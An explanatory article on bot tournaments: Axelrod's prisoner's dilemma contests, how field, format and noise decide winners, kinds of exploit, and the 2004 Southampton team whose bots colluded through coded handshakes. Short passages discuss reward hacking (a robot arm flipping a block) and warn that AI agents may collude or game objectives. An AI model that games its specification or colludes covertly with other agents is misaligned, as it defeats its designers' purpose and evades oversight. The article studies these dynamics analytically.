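# What programming tournaments between bots reveal about adversarial co-evolution and exploits

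## How bot tournaments work and what counts as an exploit

In a bot tournament, each entrant submits a bot, a program that plays a game without human help, and the organiser's software runs the bots against one another and ranks them by score. Programmers have held such contests since at least August 1961, when staff at Bell Laboratories made self-copying programs compete for the memory of a single machine, according to the lab's *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971). Researchers have since used tournaments to study how cooperation can arise among self-interested players and how well one program can predict another. By 2026, AI systems were writing some of the bots.

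The documentation of the Axelrod Python library, a software package for running tournaments, opens with a match of only five turns between two bots, Alternator and Tit for Tat. They play the prisoner's dilemma, in which both bots choose on each turn whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The library's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament* gives the scoring. Two cooperators get 3 points each, written (3,3), and two defectors get 1 each, (1,1). If only one bot defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, written (5,0) or (0,5). Alternator switches between cooperating and defecting regardless of what its opponent does. Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move.

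| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternator | C (3) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) | 13 |
| Tit for Tat | C (3) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) | 13 |

The match ends in a tie, and both bots score less than the 15 points each would have earned from steady cooperation. On any single turn, though, a bot scores more by defecting, whatever its opponent does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Mutual defection is therefore the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. Repetition complicates this because a bot can base its next move on what the other has done so far.

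### What the author decides and what the organiser decides

A bot's author controls only its code, and the organiser sets nearly everything else that affects the result, including the payoffs and the length of the match. Had the match above stopped after four turns, Alternator would have won 13–8. It beats Tit for Tat by five points whenever the number of turns is even and ties whenever the number is odd, so the organiser's choice of length decides whether Alternator wins or ties. Match lengths vary a good deal in practice. The Axelrod Python library's *Glossary* gives a default of 200 turns, and the library's *Include probabilistic endings* describes a setting in which each turn has a fixed chance of being the last. The rules of *The Darwin Game* (2020), a tournament on the discussion site LessWrong, promised at least 100 turns and kept the true number secret. When the length is secret,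 a bot has to keep its opponent cooperating, because it can't save a defection for the last turn, when the opponent can no longer retaliate.

Organisers may also add noise, a small probability that the software swaps a bot's chosen action for the other one. Noise affects bots that retaliate the most, since one accidental defection can make two copies of Tit for Tat take turns defecting.

A bot's result also depends on the field, the set of opponents it meets. *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999) announced a contest in September 1999 for bots that play rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random is a well-known safe strategy in this game, because no opponent can beat it on average. Billings refused random entries and added that nobody should want to submit one, because a random bot would finish near the middle of the rankings. It never loses much, but it also gains nothing from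 weak opponents, and Billings had made sure that there would be some. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts 43 bots in the resulting population, including 18 seeds that the organiser supplied. One seed played rock every time. Entrants knew in advance that such bots would be there, so the sensible aim was to find them and win as much as possible from them.

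Organisers have also made different choices about access to the opponent's code. Billings kept opponents anonymous and allowed no memory of earlier encounters. *The Darwin Game* gave every bot a function that returned its opponent's source code. At Bell Laboratories, players read each other's programs after every game so they could change their strategies for the next one.

The last component is the referee software, which runs the bots and keeps the score. The 1961 game had an umpire program that tracked which species of program held which part of memory, and the rules barred the competing programs from looking inside the umpire. The players could have enforced this rule by having the machine check each instruction before carrying it out. Instead, they ran the programs directly, which they estimated made the game 20 or 30 times faster, and relied on everyone seeing everyone's code afterwards.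 When a machine writes the bots and nobody reads the code, tournament organizers have to weigh speed against enforcement again.

### From match scores to a winner

The most common format is the round robin, in which every bot plays every other and the organiser adds up the scores. When chance affects the results, organisers repeat the whole round robin to reduce its effect. Suppose a third bot, Cooperator, which always cooperates, joins the two above. The table shows the points the bot on the left earns in a five-turn match. It includes matches between copies of the same bot, which matter below.

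| | against Cooperator | against Alternator | against Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| Alternator | 19 | 11 | 13 |
| Tit for Tat | 15 | 13 | 15 |

Without the matches between copies of the same bot, Alternator wins the round robin with 32 points, ahead of Tit for Tat with 28 and Cooperator with 24. The Axelrod Python library ranks the three in the same order. Alternator's win comes entirely from its match against Cooperator, where it scores 19 points. It only draws with Tit for Tat.

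An evolutionary tournament runs in rounds, and a bot's score in one round sets its share of the population in the next. In *The Darwin Game* each entrant began with 100 copies of a program in a common pool, the software paired the copies at random, and each program's percentage of all points scored became its percentage of the next pool. As a formula:

new share = (old share × average points per copy) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all bots)

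Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose 1980s prisoner's dilemma tournaments made the method famous, used a similar calculation that starts from the payoff table of a finished tournament. *Run Axelrod's Ecological Variant*, from the Axelrod Python library, reproduces his approach.

If the three bots each start with a third of the pool, a copy now meets its own kind as often as it meets either rival. Cooperator then averages 13 points a match, and the other two average 14⅓. Dividing each average by the total of all three gives Cooperator 31.2% of the next pool and Alternator and Tit for Tat 34.4% each. Alternator no longer leads because two Alternators keep defecting on each other, while two Tit for Tats never do. One round later, Cooperator has 29.2%, Alternator 35.3% and Tit for Tat 35.6%.

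Tit for Tat's lead then keeps growing. If *c* is Cooperator's share, Tit for Tat's average exceeds Alternator's by 2 − 6*c* points, which is positive when *c* is below one third. Cooperator's share falls in every round in which any Alternators remain, so Alternator loses the opponents it exploits, and its own share then shrinks. The same three programs, with the same payoffs and match length, have different winners in a round robin and an evolutionary tournament.

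Billings ran a round robin alongside an elimination format, which removed the lowest finishers in stages until only strong programs were left. He called the elimination format "evolutionary", although no bot's share grew in it. He expected the round robin to reward the bot that took the most from weak opponents, and the elimination format to reward the bot that beat everyone, even narrowly.

### When the bots change in answer to each other

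An evolutionary tournament changes only the proportion of each bot in the population. In co-evolution, the bots themselves repeatedly adapt to one another, so each faces a different test as its opponents change. The adaptation can come from a person rewriting a bot after a defeat or from an algorithm that mutates programs and keeps the winners. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) stresses that scores in this process come from contests with other members of the population rather than from an absolute measure. A bot's score may therefore rise simply because its opponents have got worse.

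Researchers hope for an arms race, in which each side's improvement forces the other to respond and both become stronger, but they often fail to get one. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) lists common problems, including populations that cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, where each generation beats the last but nobody improves over the long run. In such a cycle, strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a game as transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. One can rank the strategies from best to worst only in a transitive game. The players at Bell Laboratories saw a cycle in their memory game within weeks of inventing it. When species A grew at the expense of B, it became vulnerable to C, "and so on in rotation".

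A bot can also overfit, meaning that its author or its training has tuned it so closely to its current opponents that it does poorly against others. Measuring this requires opponents the bot has not met. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a study of the programming game Core War, defines a bot's generality as the share of opponents not met in training that it defeats or ties.

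People were already disputing how much of a tournament win is overfitting in 1999. In the newsgroup where Billings announced his contest, Randolph Jones argued that any non-random bot is predictable and so must lose to some opponent, which would make the result depend on luck in who else entered. Billings answered that strong programs are objectively stronger and that the exact field would have little effect on the outcome. David desJardins then asked why, in that case, Billings was seeding the contest with stupid programs. DesJardins had a point, because Billings's own reason for turning away random bots depended on the presence of weak ones, and a ranking that is stable across many fields containing weak bots can still change when there are none.

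Self-play trains a system against itself, its earlier versions or related systems. It provides endless opponents at about the right level, and it helped produce the programs that surpassed the best human players of Go and chess. Usually, one player's strategy stays fixed while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a famous weakness of this arrangement, in which the learner overfits to its current opponent and forgets how to beat older ones. Trainers commonly respond by drawing opponents from a pool of past versions.

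### Three kinds of exploit

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on an objective as written in a way its designer did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to flip the block upside down instead. Some later authors distinguish the two terms by when the behavior arises. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what a model learns in training and studies specification gaming in models already in use.

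A surprising tournament win may or may not be gaming, so it helps to name the possibilities separately. The examples below are invented and all come from a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

An *opponent exploit* takes advantage of one particular opponent's weakness while staying within the rules and their purpose. For example, a bot might defect once on the third turn and, if its opponent keeps cooperating, defect for the rest of the match. This is ordinary good play, and it was the purpose of Billings's contest.

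A *rule exploit* is a win that the written rules allow but that defeats the purpose of the contest. Suppose the rules award both sides 3 points a turn if a bot fails to finish a match in time. A bot that stalls whenever it falls behind will collect the reward for cooperation without cooperating.

An *engine exploit* targets the software that runs or scores the game. For example, if the referee program stores scores in memory that bots can write to, a bot can add a thousand points to its own.

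These kinds of exploit differ in who has to fix them. The losing bot's author can fix the weakness behind an opponent exploit, while a rule exploit requires a new rule and an engine exploit requires safer software. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of AI systems finding unintended solutions. They distinguish flawed scoring, which the designer has to rewrite, from gaps in the environment, which the designer has to close, though they call the boundary fuzzy.

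What counts as an exploit is fuzzy in tournaments as well. At Bell Laboratories, each program could declare up to 20 of its memory cells protected against attack. One player, Douglas McIlroy, then wrote a 15-cell program that could have protected all of itself and become immortal. The group caught this rule exploit early and lowered the limit. The entry that Tim Dierks sent to Billings is harder to classify. It worked out the state of the tournament's random number generator and so beat the random bot every time. The program altered nothing and arguably only predicted its opponent, as the contest asked, but it relied on a flaw in the organiser's software rather than in the opponent's strategy. Billings had already described cracking the generator as "not in the spirit of the competition". He kept the program out of the official event and congratulated Dierks.

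To tell which kind of exploit a bot is using, one therefore has to know the contest's purpose as well as the bot's behaviour, and organisers do not always write that purpose down. *The Darwin Game* gave bots a way to read their opponents' source code, which would have been cheating in Billings's contest. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate a brilliant unexpected solution from an unwanted one, and that the two lie on a spectrum.

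### The question for AI systems

Bot tournaments are relevant to more than hobbyists' programs. Kumar and colleagues expect that as more language models are deployed and interact, they will start to adapt to one another as co-evolving programs do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists conflict and collusion as two of the ways groups of AI systems can fail, and selection pressure as one of the causes. *The AI risk repository* (2024) defines collusion as undesired cooperation between AI agents, and warns that individually safe agents may be dangerous together.

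Tournaments provide several decades of evidence on these questions, with known rules and complete records of play. But each result depends on a particular payoff table, set of entrants and referee program, and the example of Alternator and Tit for Tat shows that a small change can produce a different winner. Which of these results, if any, should carry over to AI systems that compete in training or in use?

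## The iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments: how the winner depends on the field

Tit for Tat's victories in both of the contests whose results Axelrod published in 1980 are the best-known result of any bot tournament. Social scientists have recommended the strategy for handling conflicts ever since. Other researchers have rerun, enlarged and altered Axelrod's contests, so there is now good evidence on how much Tit for Tat's success depended on the opponents it happened to meet.

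### Axelrod's two tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod invited 14 scholars who had published on the prisoner's dilemma to submit a bot each. He presented his report, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), as a primer on how to play the repeated game well. Every bot played 200 turns against each of the others, against a copy of itself and against Random, a bot that cooperates half the time. With the payoffs from the previous section, two bots that cooperated throughout earned 600 points each, and two that defected throughout earned 200 each. Axelrod ranked the bots by total points. Tit for Tat, the simplest program in the field, won with an average of 504 points a match.

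For the second tournament, Axelrod also invited the public, including readers of computer hobbyist magazines. The 62 entrants knew how the first contest had gone and could design their bots accordingly, as Axelrod (1980) explains in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Unlike in the first tournament, they didn't know how long a match would last. Tit for Tat, entered by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won again.

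Tit for Tat finished first without outscoring any opponent in a match. It defects only on the turn after its opponent does, so by the end of a match it has defected as often as the opponent, or once less if the opponent defected on the last turn. Each one-sided defection shifts the difference between the two scores by five points, so Tit for Tat either ties a match or loses it by exactly five. It can still finish first because the organiser ranks bots by total points, and a bot that loses narrowly after a long spell of cooperation earns far more points than one that wins a match full of defections.

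Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning it never defects first. It retaliates at once, which discourages further defection. It forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again, and its behaviour is clear enough for an opponent to work out. He also advised players not to envy an opponent who scores more.

### Two opponents decided the first tournament

The top eight bots in the first tournament were all nice by Axelrod's definition, and they scored between 594 and 602 points against one another. Their order therefore depended almost entirely on how they did against the other seven bots. Axelrod called two of those seven, Graaskamp's and Downing's entries, kingmakers. Tit for Tat scored 597 against each of them. The other nice bots scored between 307 and 433 against Graaskamp's entry. They scored between 158 and 309 against Downing's, except for Tideman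 and Chieruzzi's bot, which scored 601.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the full table of scores. (Amnon Rapoport, the first author, is not the Rapoport who entered Tit for Tat.) No match affected any other, so one can strike an entrant from the table and add up the rest again:

| Total points | Full field | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without both |
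|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 7,568 | 6,971 | 6,971 | 6,374 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 7,507 | 7,197 | 6,906 | 6,596 |
| Nydegger | 7,288 | 6,855 | 7,130 | 6,697 |

If Graaskamp had not been in the field, Tideman and Chieruzzi would have won. Removing only Downing would have made Nydegger the winner. With both Graaskamp and Downing removed, Nydegger would also have won, and Tit for Tat would have finished last among the eight nice bots.

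The format also affected which bot won. Rapoport and colleagues split the 15 bots into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all, and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for Tat won only 11% of these two-stage contests, against 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's bot and 25% for Stein and Rapoport's. The scores suggest that those two bots gained an edge by defecting at the end. Each earned 600 points against Tit for Tat, which is what a bot gets by cooperating for 198 turns and then defecting on the last two (594 + 5 + 1), while Tit for Tat got 595. A five-point lead makes little difference when kingmakers are in the field, but it decides a final between nice bots.

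Rapoport and colleagues also rank the bots by matches won, which puts Tit for Tat last with none. This objection is weaker, because a bot that always defects can never lose a match of the prisoner's dilemma. Counting wins therefore rewards defection, even though two bots that always defect get 200 points each instead of the 600 they would get by cooperating. In a 2004 tournament with 223 bots, those that won more matches tended to score fewer points. Rapoport and colleagues have a stronger objection to the payoffs, for which Axelrod gave no particular justification. They cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoff tables produced different winners.

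### Rerunning the second tournament

Only the published report survives from the first tournament, so nobody can rerun it from its code. All 63 programs from the second tournament survive in one Fortran file on a University of Michigan web page last updated in 1996, but the software that ran the matches has disappeared. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the old programs to compile again and wrote an adapter that lets the Axelrod Python library call each original function, so they did not have to reinterpret what a program from 1979 was supposed to do.

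Knight and colleagues also had to work out a missing match length. Axelrod had drawn five lengths in advance and used the same five for every pair, but his article lists only four: 63, 77, 151 and 308 turns. They inferred from his stated average of 151 that the fifth was 156.

Some of the bots make random choices, so Axelrod's published ranking is only one possible outcome. Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat had the highest average score, at 2.88 points a turn, but it finished first in only 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, third in 1980, won 31% of them. With different random numbers, Borufsen's bot might well have won Axelrod's tournament, and he could hardly have attributed its success to simplicity. The bot behaves much like Tit for Tat but has routines for breaking out of mutual defection, and every 25 turns it checks whether its opponent looks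 random or hostile.

Most of the other bots finished within three places of their original rank. Near the top, Danny Champion's bot moved the most, falling from second to twelfth. Its code has a bug that never resets its count of the opponent's cooperative moves, so the count can carry over from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues ran a corrected version, and it is unclear whether the bug affected the 1980 result.

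The field was a friendly one. Its bots cooperated on 75% of turns on average, probably because many entrants had read about the first tournament and written bots to get along with Tit for Tat. To see how much that helped, the researchers added bots from the library's stock of 209 others. With one newcomer, Tit for Tat won 85% of the possible tournaments, and with two, three and four newcomers it won 72%, 61% and 75%. (These figures come from scores averaged over 250 repetitions, so one shouldn't compare them with the 63% above, which counts single runs.) Four newcomers among 67 bots do not change a field much, however, and larger changes did more damage:

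- When the researchers added the bots from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, Tit for Tat came fourth. The winner was a generous version of a zero-determinant strategy, a type of bot that chooses its probabilities of cooperating so as to force a fixed linear relation between the two players' scores. Extortionate versions of the same idea did not reach the top.
- With 1% noise in the original field, cooperation fell to 65% of turns. Borufsen's bot dropped to tenth, and Tit for Tat finished below it.
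- In a field of all 272 bots without noise, Borufsen's was the best of the original entries, in 16th place.

Knight and colleagues concede that the noisy rerun is a little unfair to the original entrants, who would have written different bots had the rules mentioned noise. That adds to the evidence that authors fit their bots to the contest they expect.

### Bots trained against a known field

Most of the bots at the top of the 272-bot field were trained rather than designed by hand. Harper, Knight and colleagues had trained them to score as many points as possible against the library's collection, which then held more than 170 opponents (*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2017).

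The most successful trained bot, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, is a lookup table that chooses its move based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Those six moves, with two options each, make 64 possible situations, and the table holds one response for each. A variant called Gambler holds a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed response. Other trained bots are finite state machines, which use their current state and the opponent's last move to pick an action and a next state, or hidden Markov models, which do the same with probabilities. The rest are small neural networks whose inputs include how often the opponent has defected so far.

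The researchers trained most of these with an evolutionary algorithm. It scored 40 candidates against the opponents, kept the best ten, replaced the rest with mutated and recombined copies, and repeated this for 500 generations. They trained the Gamblers with particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate's settings shift gradually towards the best settings found so far by the group.

Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 bots 50,000 times, with 200 turns per match. Trained bots took the first 11 places. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 averaged 2.955 points a turn and never finished below eighth, while Tit for Tat never won. The results supported part of Axelrod's advice. The leading bots never defected first, and the top one outscored only about 48 of its 175 opponents in a typical run, whereas a bot that always defects outscored about 162 but finished far from the top on points.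 The results went against his case for simplicity and the idea that one should leave weak opponents alone. The trained bots quickly identified which opponents they could punish to gain points.

The ranking changed when the researchers flipped 5% of moves at random. DBS, a human-designed bot built to tell accidental defections from intended ones, won at least three quarters of the runs. Two bots trained with noise came next, and EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 dropped out of the top 15. Harper and colleagues suggest that a table covering only the last two turns cannot distinguish accidents from probing, apology and retaliation.

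The 2017 experiment can't show whether the trained bots learned to play the game in general or only against this collection of opponents, because the researchers set no opponents aside for a final test. They had trained most of the bots on an earlier version of the library, which lacked DBS and several others, so a few opponents were new. The 272-bot field of Knight and colleagues is a somewhat better check. The 63 programs from 1980 made up nearly a quarter of it, and trained bots still took seven of the top eight places. However, the library already contained modern versions of some of those programs, and the rest of the field was the collection the bots had trained on. The generality measure that Kumar and colleagues use for Core War would not help here, since a bot that always defects never loses a match and would score 100%.

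### Random fields and random rules

Another way to test a strategy is to vary the field, the settings and the rules together. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) took 195 bots from the library, drew a random subset of them along with a random match length and other settings, and ran that field under four sets of rules. They did this more than 11,000 times, for a total of 45,686 tournaments, and compared the bots by their median finish on a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last).

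| Rules | Best bot | Median finish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, no noise | Evolved HMM 5 | 0.007 |
| Fixed length, noise | Grumpy | 0.140 |
| Random ending, no noise | Fortress4 | 0.013 |
| Random ending and noise | Alternator | 0.304 |

Tit for Tat had its best results under the first set of rules, where its median rank was 0.34, about a third of the way down the field. The bots trained by Harper and colleagues took ten of the top 15 places under those rules. They kept their lead in fields of very different sizes, which is evidence of robustness, although all of those fields were drawn from the same library.

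The other three rows need more caution. Glynatsi and Knight drew the noise level from anywhere between 0 and 100%, and above 50% a bot usually plays the opposite of the move its code selects. Grumpy and the bots just behind it rank so high because of those tournaments. Below 50% noise, a bot called MEM2 comes first, and a version of Tit for Tat that never forgives two defections in a row comes second.

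The random endings have a similar problem, because the chance that a match would stop after any given turn also ranged from 0 to 100%. The average match therefore lasted fewer than ten turns in about nine tournaments out of ten, and two turns or fewer in half of all tournaments. Bots gain little from building up cooperation in such short matches, and the bot that always defects had the second-best median finish. When the chance of ending was below 10%, trained bots and retaliators returned to the top. Alternator, which won the three-bot round robin in the previous section, came first under noise and random endings mostly because no bot did well there, and its own median finish was almost a third of the way down.

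The strongest predictor of success was how often a bot cooperated compared with the rest of its field. With a fixed length and no noise, the successful bots cooperated about as much as the average or median bot did. With random endings, the best cooperation rate was about a tenth of the median bot's. A summary of the later, published version, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), describes winners as nice, reciprocal, clever, adaptable and slightly envious. The envy directly contradicts Axelrod, and the cleverness fits badly with his preference for simple rules. The finding about cooperation rates is hard to use as advice, because someone writing a bot doesn't know how much the field will cooperate, and the bot's own rate depends partly on how its opponents treat it.

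### What happens when everyone knows the last turn

Axelrod hid the match length in his second tournament to stop bots from exploiting a known end. A 2011 LessWrong tournament left that exploit open, as its announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory*, told entrants that every match would last exactly 100 turns. On each turn, both bots scored 4 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 7 and the other scored 0. The organiser ran a round robin and then an evolutionary tournament of 100 generations with about 2,000 copies in the pool.

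An entry by a user called malthrin won both. It played a version of Tit for Tat and defected on turns 99 and 100. Six bots never defected first, and none of them reached the top five of the round robin. Four people submitted a bot that always defects, which won or tied every match but finished below the random bot.

The organiser later added 11 bots written by readers of a personal blog and let the population run for 1,000 generations. By generation 600 only three kinds were left. Malthrin's bot had 932 copies, another bot that defected on the last two turns had 692, and Second Chance, which defected on the last three, had 374. At the end Second Chance had 1,374 copies and the other two had 625 between them.

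The payoffs explain this. T0 is plain Tit for Tat, T1 is Tit for Tat except that it always defects on the last turn, T2 always defects on the last two, and so on. The table shows how many points the bot on the left earns in a 100-turn match.

| | against T0 | against T1 | against T2 | against T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 400 | 396 | 393 | 390 |
| T1 | 403 | 397 | 393 | 390 |
| T2 | 400 | 400 | 394 | 390 |
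| T3 | 397 | 397 | 397 | 391 |
| T4 | 394 | 394 | 394 | 394 |

In every column the highest score belongs to the bot that starts defecting exactly one turn before its opponent. It gets 7 points on that turn instead of 4, and the opponent can't punish it because both were going to defect for the rest of the match anyway. In a population of T2s with a few T3s, a T3 scores 397 against a T2, while another T2 scores 394. Against a T3, a T3 scores 391 and a T2 scores 390. The T3s do better against both opponents, so their share of the population grows whatever the mix. The same holds for any bot and the one that defects a turn earlier.

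The first column shows why Second Chance had to survive until its opponents were defecting earlier. Against plain Tit for Tat, a T3 gets 397 points, fewer than the 400 that Tit for Tat gets against a copy of itself. A bot that starts defecting much earlier than its opponents loses more from the end of cooperation than it gains from the surprise.

Each step lowers the population's average score by three points a match. If nothing interrupts the process, it ends with every bot defecting on all 100 turns and earning 100 points instead of 400. This is also the Nash equilibrium when the length of the game is known. Nobody can punish a defection on turn 100, so both players defect there. Their choices on turn 99 then can't affect what follows, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first.

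Real populations may never reach constant defection. A commenter on the announcement argued that it would take over an infinite population that started with every variant, but then simulated a population of 2,000. After several hundred generations, the earliest defectors still alive started defecting around turn 80, because the more aggressive variants had died out before they could do well against the field. Even if constant defection took over, new bots could displace it. Two Tit for Tats earn 400 points whenever they meet, so by the same payoffs they would outscore constant defectors once Tit for Tats made up more than about one copy in 295. The last-turn race could then begin again among the cooperating bots.

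### What "best strategy" can mean

When every entry in the field is known, the best strategy is the one that scores the most against them, and anyone with a computer can search for it. Tit for Tat was the best entry of 1980 by this measure, but it would not have been without Graaskamp's bot in the field.

By the best strategy, game theorists often mean a Nash equilibrium strategy. When players know the game will last 100 turns, that strategy is to always defect, which did worse than choosing at random in the 2011 tournament. Its supporters had correctly worked out where players would end up if they kept adapting to each other, but the tournament's entrants were still near the start of that process.

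An author who doesn't know the opponents would do better to look for a strategy that does well across many fields. The trained bots are the strongest candidates, provided matches are long and noise is low. But even an average across fields depends on which fields are chosen, as the upside-down tournaments show, so a ranking is of little use without the list of opponents and the range of rules used to produce it.

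Entrants sometimes determine part of the field themselves. In 2004, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 bots to one tournament, about a quarter of all entries.

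## The 2004 Southampton entries: collusion that the rules allowed

The figure of 60 comes from a news report, Grossman's *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (2004), and is probably too low. The team's own paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), describes four teams of 28 bots, a total of 112 and just over half of the 223 entries. Graham Kendall and his fellow organisers held the tournament for the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's book on cooperation. Earlier contests had limited each researcher to one bot, but Kendall's group invited people to enter several.

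Southampton took the first three places. Slany and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reprints the scores from the league without noise, where the winner scored 117,057 points. The best bot from outside Southampton was Grim, which cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. It scored 100,611, so the winner was 16% ahead. Many other Southampton bots finished at the bottom of the table because they had given up their own chances to help the winner.

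### How the team played

Bots in the tournament could communicate only through their moves. Each Southampton bot therefore opened every match with a handshake, a fixed sequence of moves that it played whatever its opponent did, and checked whether the opponent's opening matched a sequence its own team used. Each team had two such sequences. One belonged to the scorer, the bot that the team wanted to win, and the other belonged to the rest, the helpers. (The press reports called them master and slaves.)

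Once a helper recognised the scorer, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the scorer defected, so the scorer got 5 points a turn and the helper got 0. Two helpers cooperated with each other. Against an outsider, a helper defected to the end, which kept down the scores of the scorer's rivals. Against outsiders, the scorer cooperated for two turns to repair any damage from the handshake and then played Tit for Tat.

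The second sequence protected the helpers from impostors. If a bot gave the helpers' handshake but then didn't cooperate, a helper started defecting against it, so an outsider gained very little by copying that handshake. An outsider could get free points only by copying the scorer's handshake, which it had almost no chance to learn because it met each bot once.

Slany had already entered a similar group in a 1988 contest, and in 1993 the French researchers Delahaye and Mathieu published a version for a game in which bots could quit a match early. Their helpers defected for 50 turns and then cooperated forever. Most opponents quit before the helpers began cooperating, but the scorer was programmed to keep playing until they did.

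### What each helper is worth

A simplified version of the tournament shows where the scorer's advantage comes from. Suppose 223 bots play one another once, in matches of equal length that are long enough for the cost of the handshake to be negligible. One team has 60 bots, a scorer and 59 helpers. The 163 outsiders cooperate with each other and with the scorer, and they answer the helpers' defection with defection. The average points per turn are then:

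- Scorer: (59 × 5 + 163 × 3) ÷ 222 = 3.53
- Outsider: (163 × 3 + 59 × 1) ÷ 222 = 2.47
- Helper: (1 × 0 + 58 × 3 + 163 × 1) ÷ 222 = 1.52

With *k* helpers, the scorer averages 3 + 2*k*/222 and an outsider averages 3 − 2*k*/222. Each helper widens the gap by 4/222, or about 0.018 points a turn, half by raising the scorer's average and half by lowering the outsider's.

| Team size | Scorer | Outsider | Gap |
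|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.53 | 2.47 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 3.17 | 2.83 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.92 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 3.04 | 2.96 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 3.01 | 2.99 | 0.02 |

A single helper is enough here because the scorer and the outsiders otherwise do equally well. In a real field, some outsider will play better than the scorer. If the best outsider earns *d* points a turn more than the scorer does against bots outside the team, a formula in Slany and Kienreich's chapter implies that helpers must make up more than *d*/(4 + *d*) of the field. For *d* = 0.3 that is 7%, or 16 helpers. The Southampton team estimated, according to Grossman, that around 20 colluding bots would have been enough.

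The actual gap was smaller than in the example. If matches averaged 200 turns, the winner earned about 2.6 points a turn and Grim about 2.3. Real outsiders did not all cooperate with one another, and Southampton had divided its bots among four teams.

The helpers score low almost entirely because they defect against outsiders. A helper loses at most 3 points a turn by giving in to the scorer, and only in one match out of 222, but it loses 2 points a turn by defecting against outsiders in 163 matches. If the helpers played Tit for Tat with outsiders instead, they would average 2.99, almost the same as the outsiders' 3.00. The scorer would still average 3.53, though its lead would halve. Slany and Kienreich call the version that defects against outsiders an empire at war and the Tit for Tat version an empire at peace.

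The large number of defectors also affected how the outsiders ranked. Grim always defects after an opponent's first defection, so it lost little to the helpers. Slany and Kienreich's own entry, OmegaTitForTat, kept offering to cooperate again and finished seven points behind Grim, with 100,604. They argue that OmegaTitForTat would have finished ahead if Grim had not played slightly more.

### Recognising a teammate through noise

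The tournament also had a noisy league, and noise is a serious problem for a handshake. For a handshake of *L* moves and a probability *γ* that any move goes wrong, Rogers and colleagues give two formulas:

chance of telling an outsider from a teammate = 1 − 2/2^*L*

chance that two teammates recognise each other = (1 − *γ*)^(2*L*)

The first follows because two of the 2^*L* possible openings belong to the team. The second requires both bots to play all *L* moves correctly. A longer handshake keeps out more impostors, but noise is more likely to disrupt it.

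The researchers tested this by adding teams of two to five bots to a field of 18 standard bots. Without noise, the best handshake was about seven moves long, whatever the size of the team or the field. Shorter handshakes let too many outsiders pass as teammates, and longer ones wasted turns. When one move in ten went wrong, two teammates using a seven-move handshake recognised each other only 23% of the time. The best length dropped to three moves, but a handshake that short still failed in nearly half of the meetings between teammates.

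Engineers routinely use error-correcting codes to recover messages that pick up errors on the way. The sender uses only a few of the possible sequences, chosen to differ from one another in many places, and the receiver picks the valid sequence closest to what arrived. In BCH, the strongest code the team used, any two of the 32 valid sequences of 15 moves differ in at least seven places, so a sequence with three errors is still closest to the one sent.

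| Handshake | Moves | Tells outsiders apart | Recognises teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 75% | 53% |
| Hamming code, corrects 1 error | 7 | 88% | 72% |
| Two Hamming codes in a row | 14 | 99% | 53% |
| BCH code, corrects 3 errors | 15 | 94% | 89% |

Using the BCH code at 10% noise, a team of two won 48% of the simulated tournaments, a team of three 86% and a team of five 96%. The scorer played Tit for Tat against outsiders, a strategy that came only sixth in the same field when no team took part. Noise seems to have helped the team overall. Accidental defections disrupted cooperation between outsiders, while teammates that had recognised each other ignored them. (How much it helped is unclear, because the paper's text and its table give different win rates for the case without noise.)

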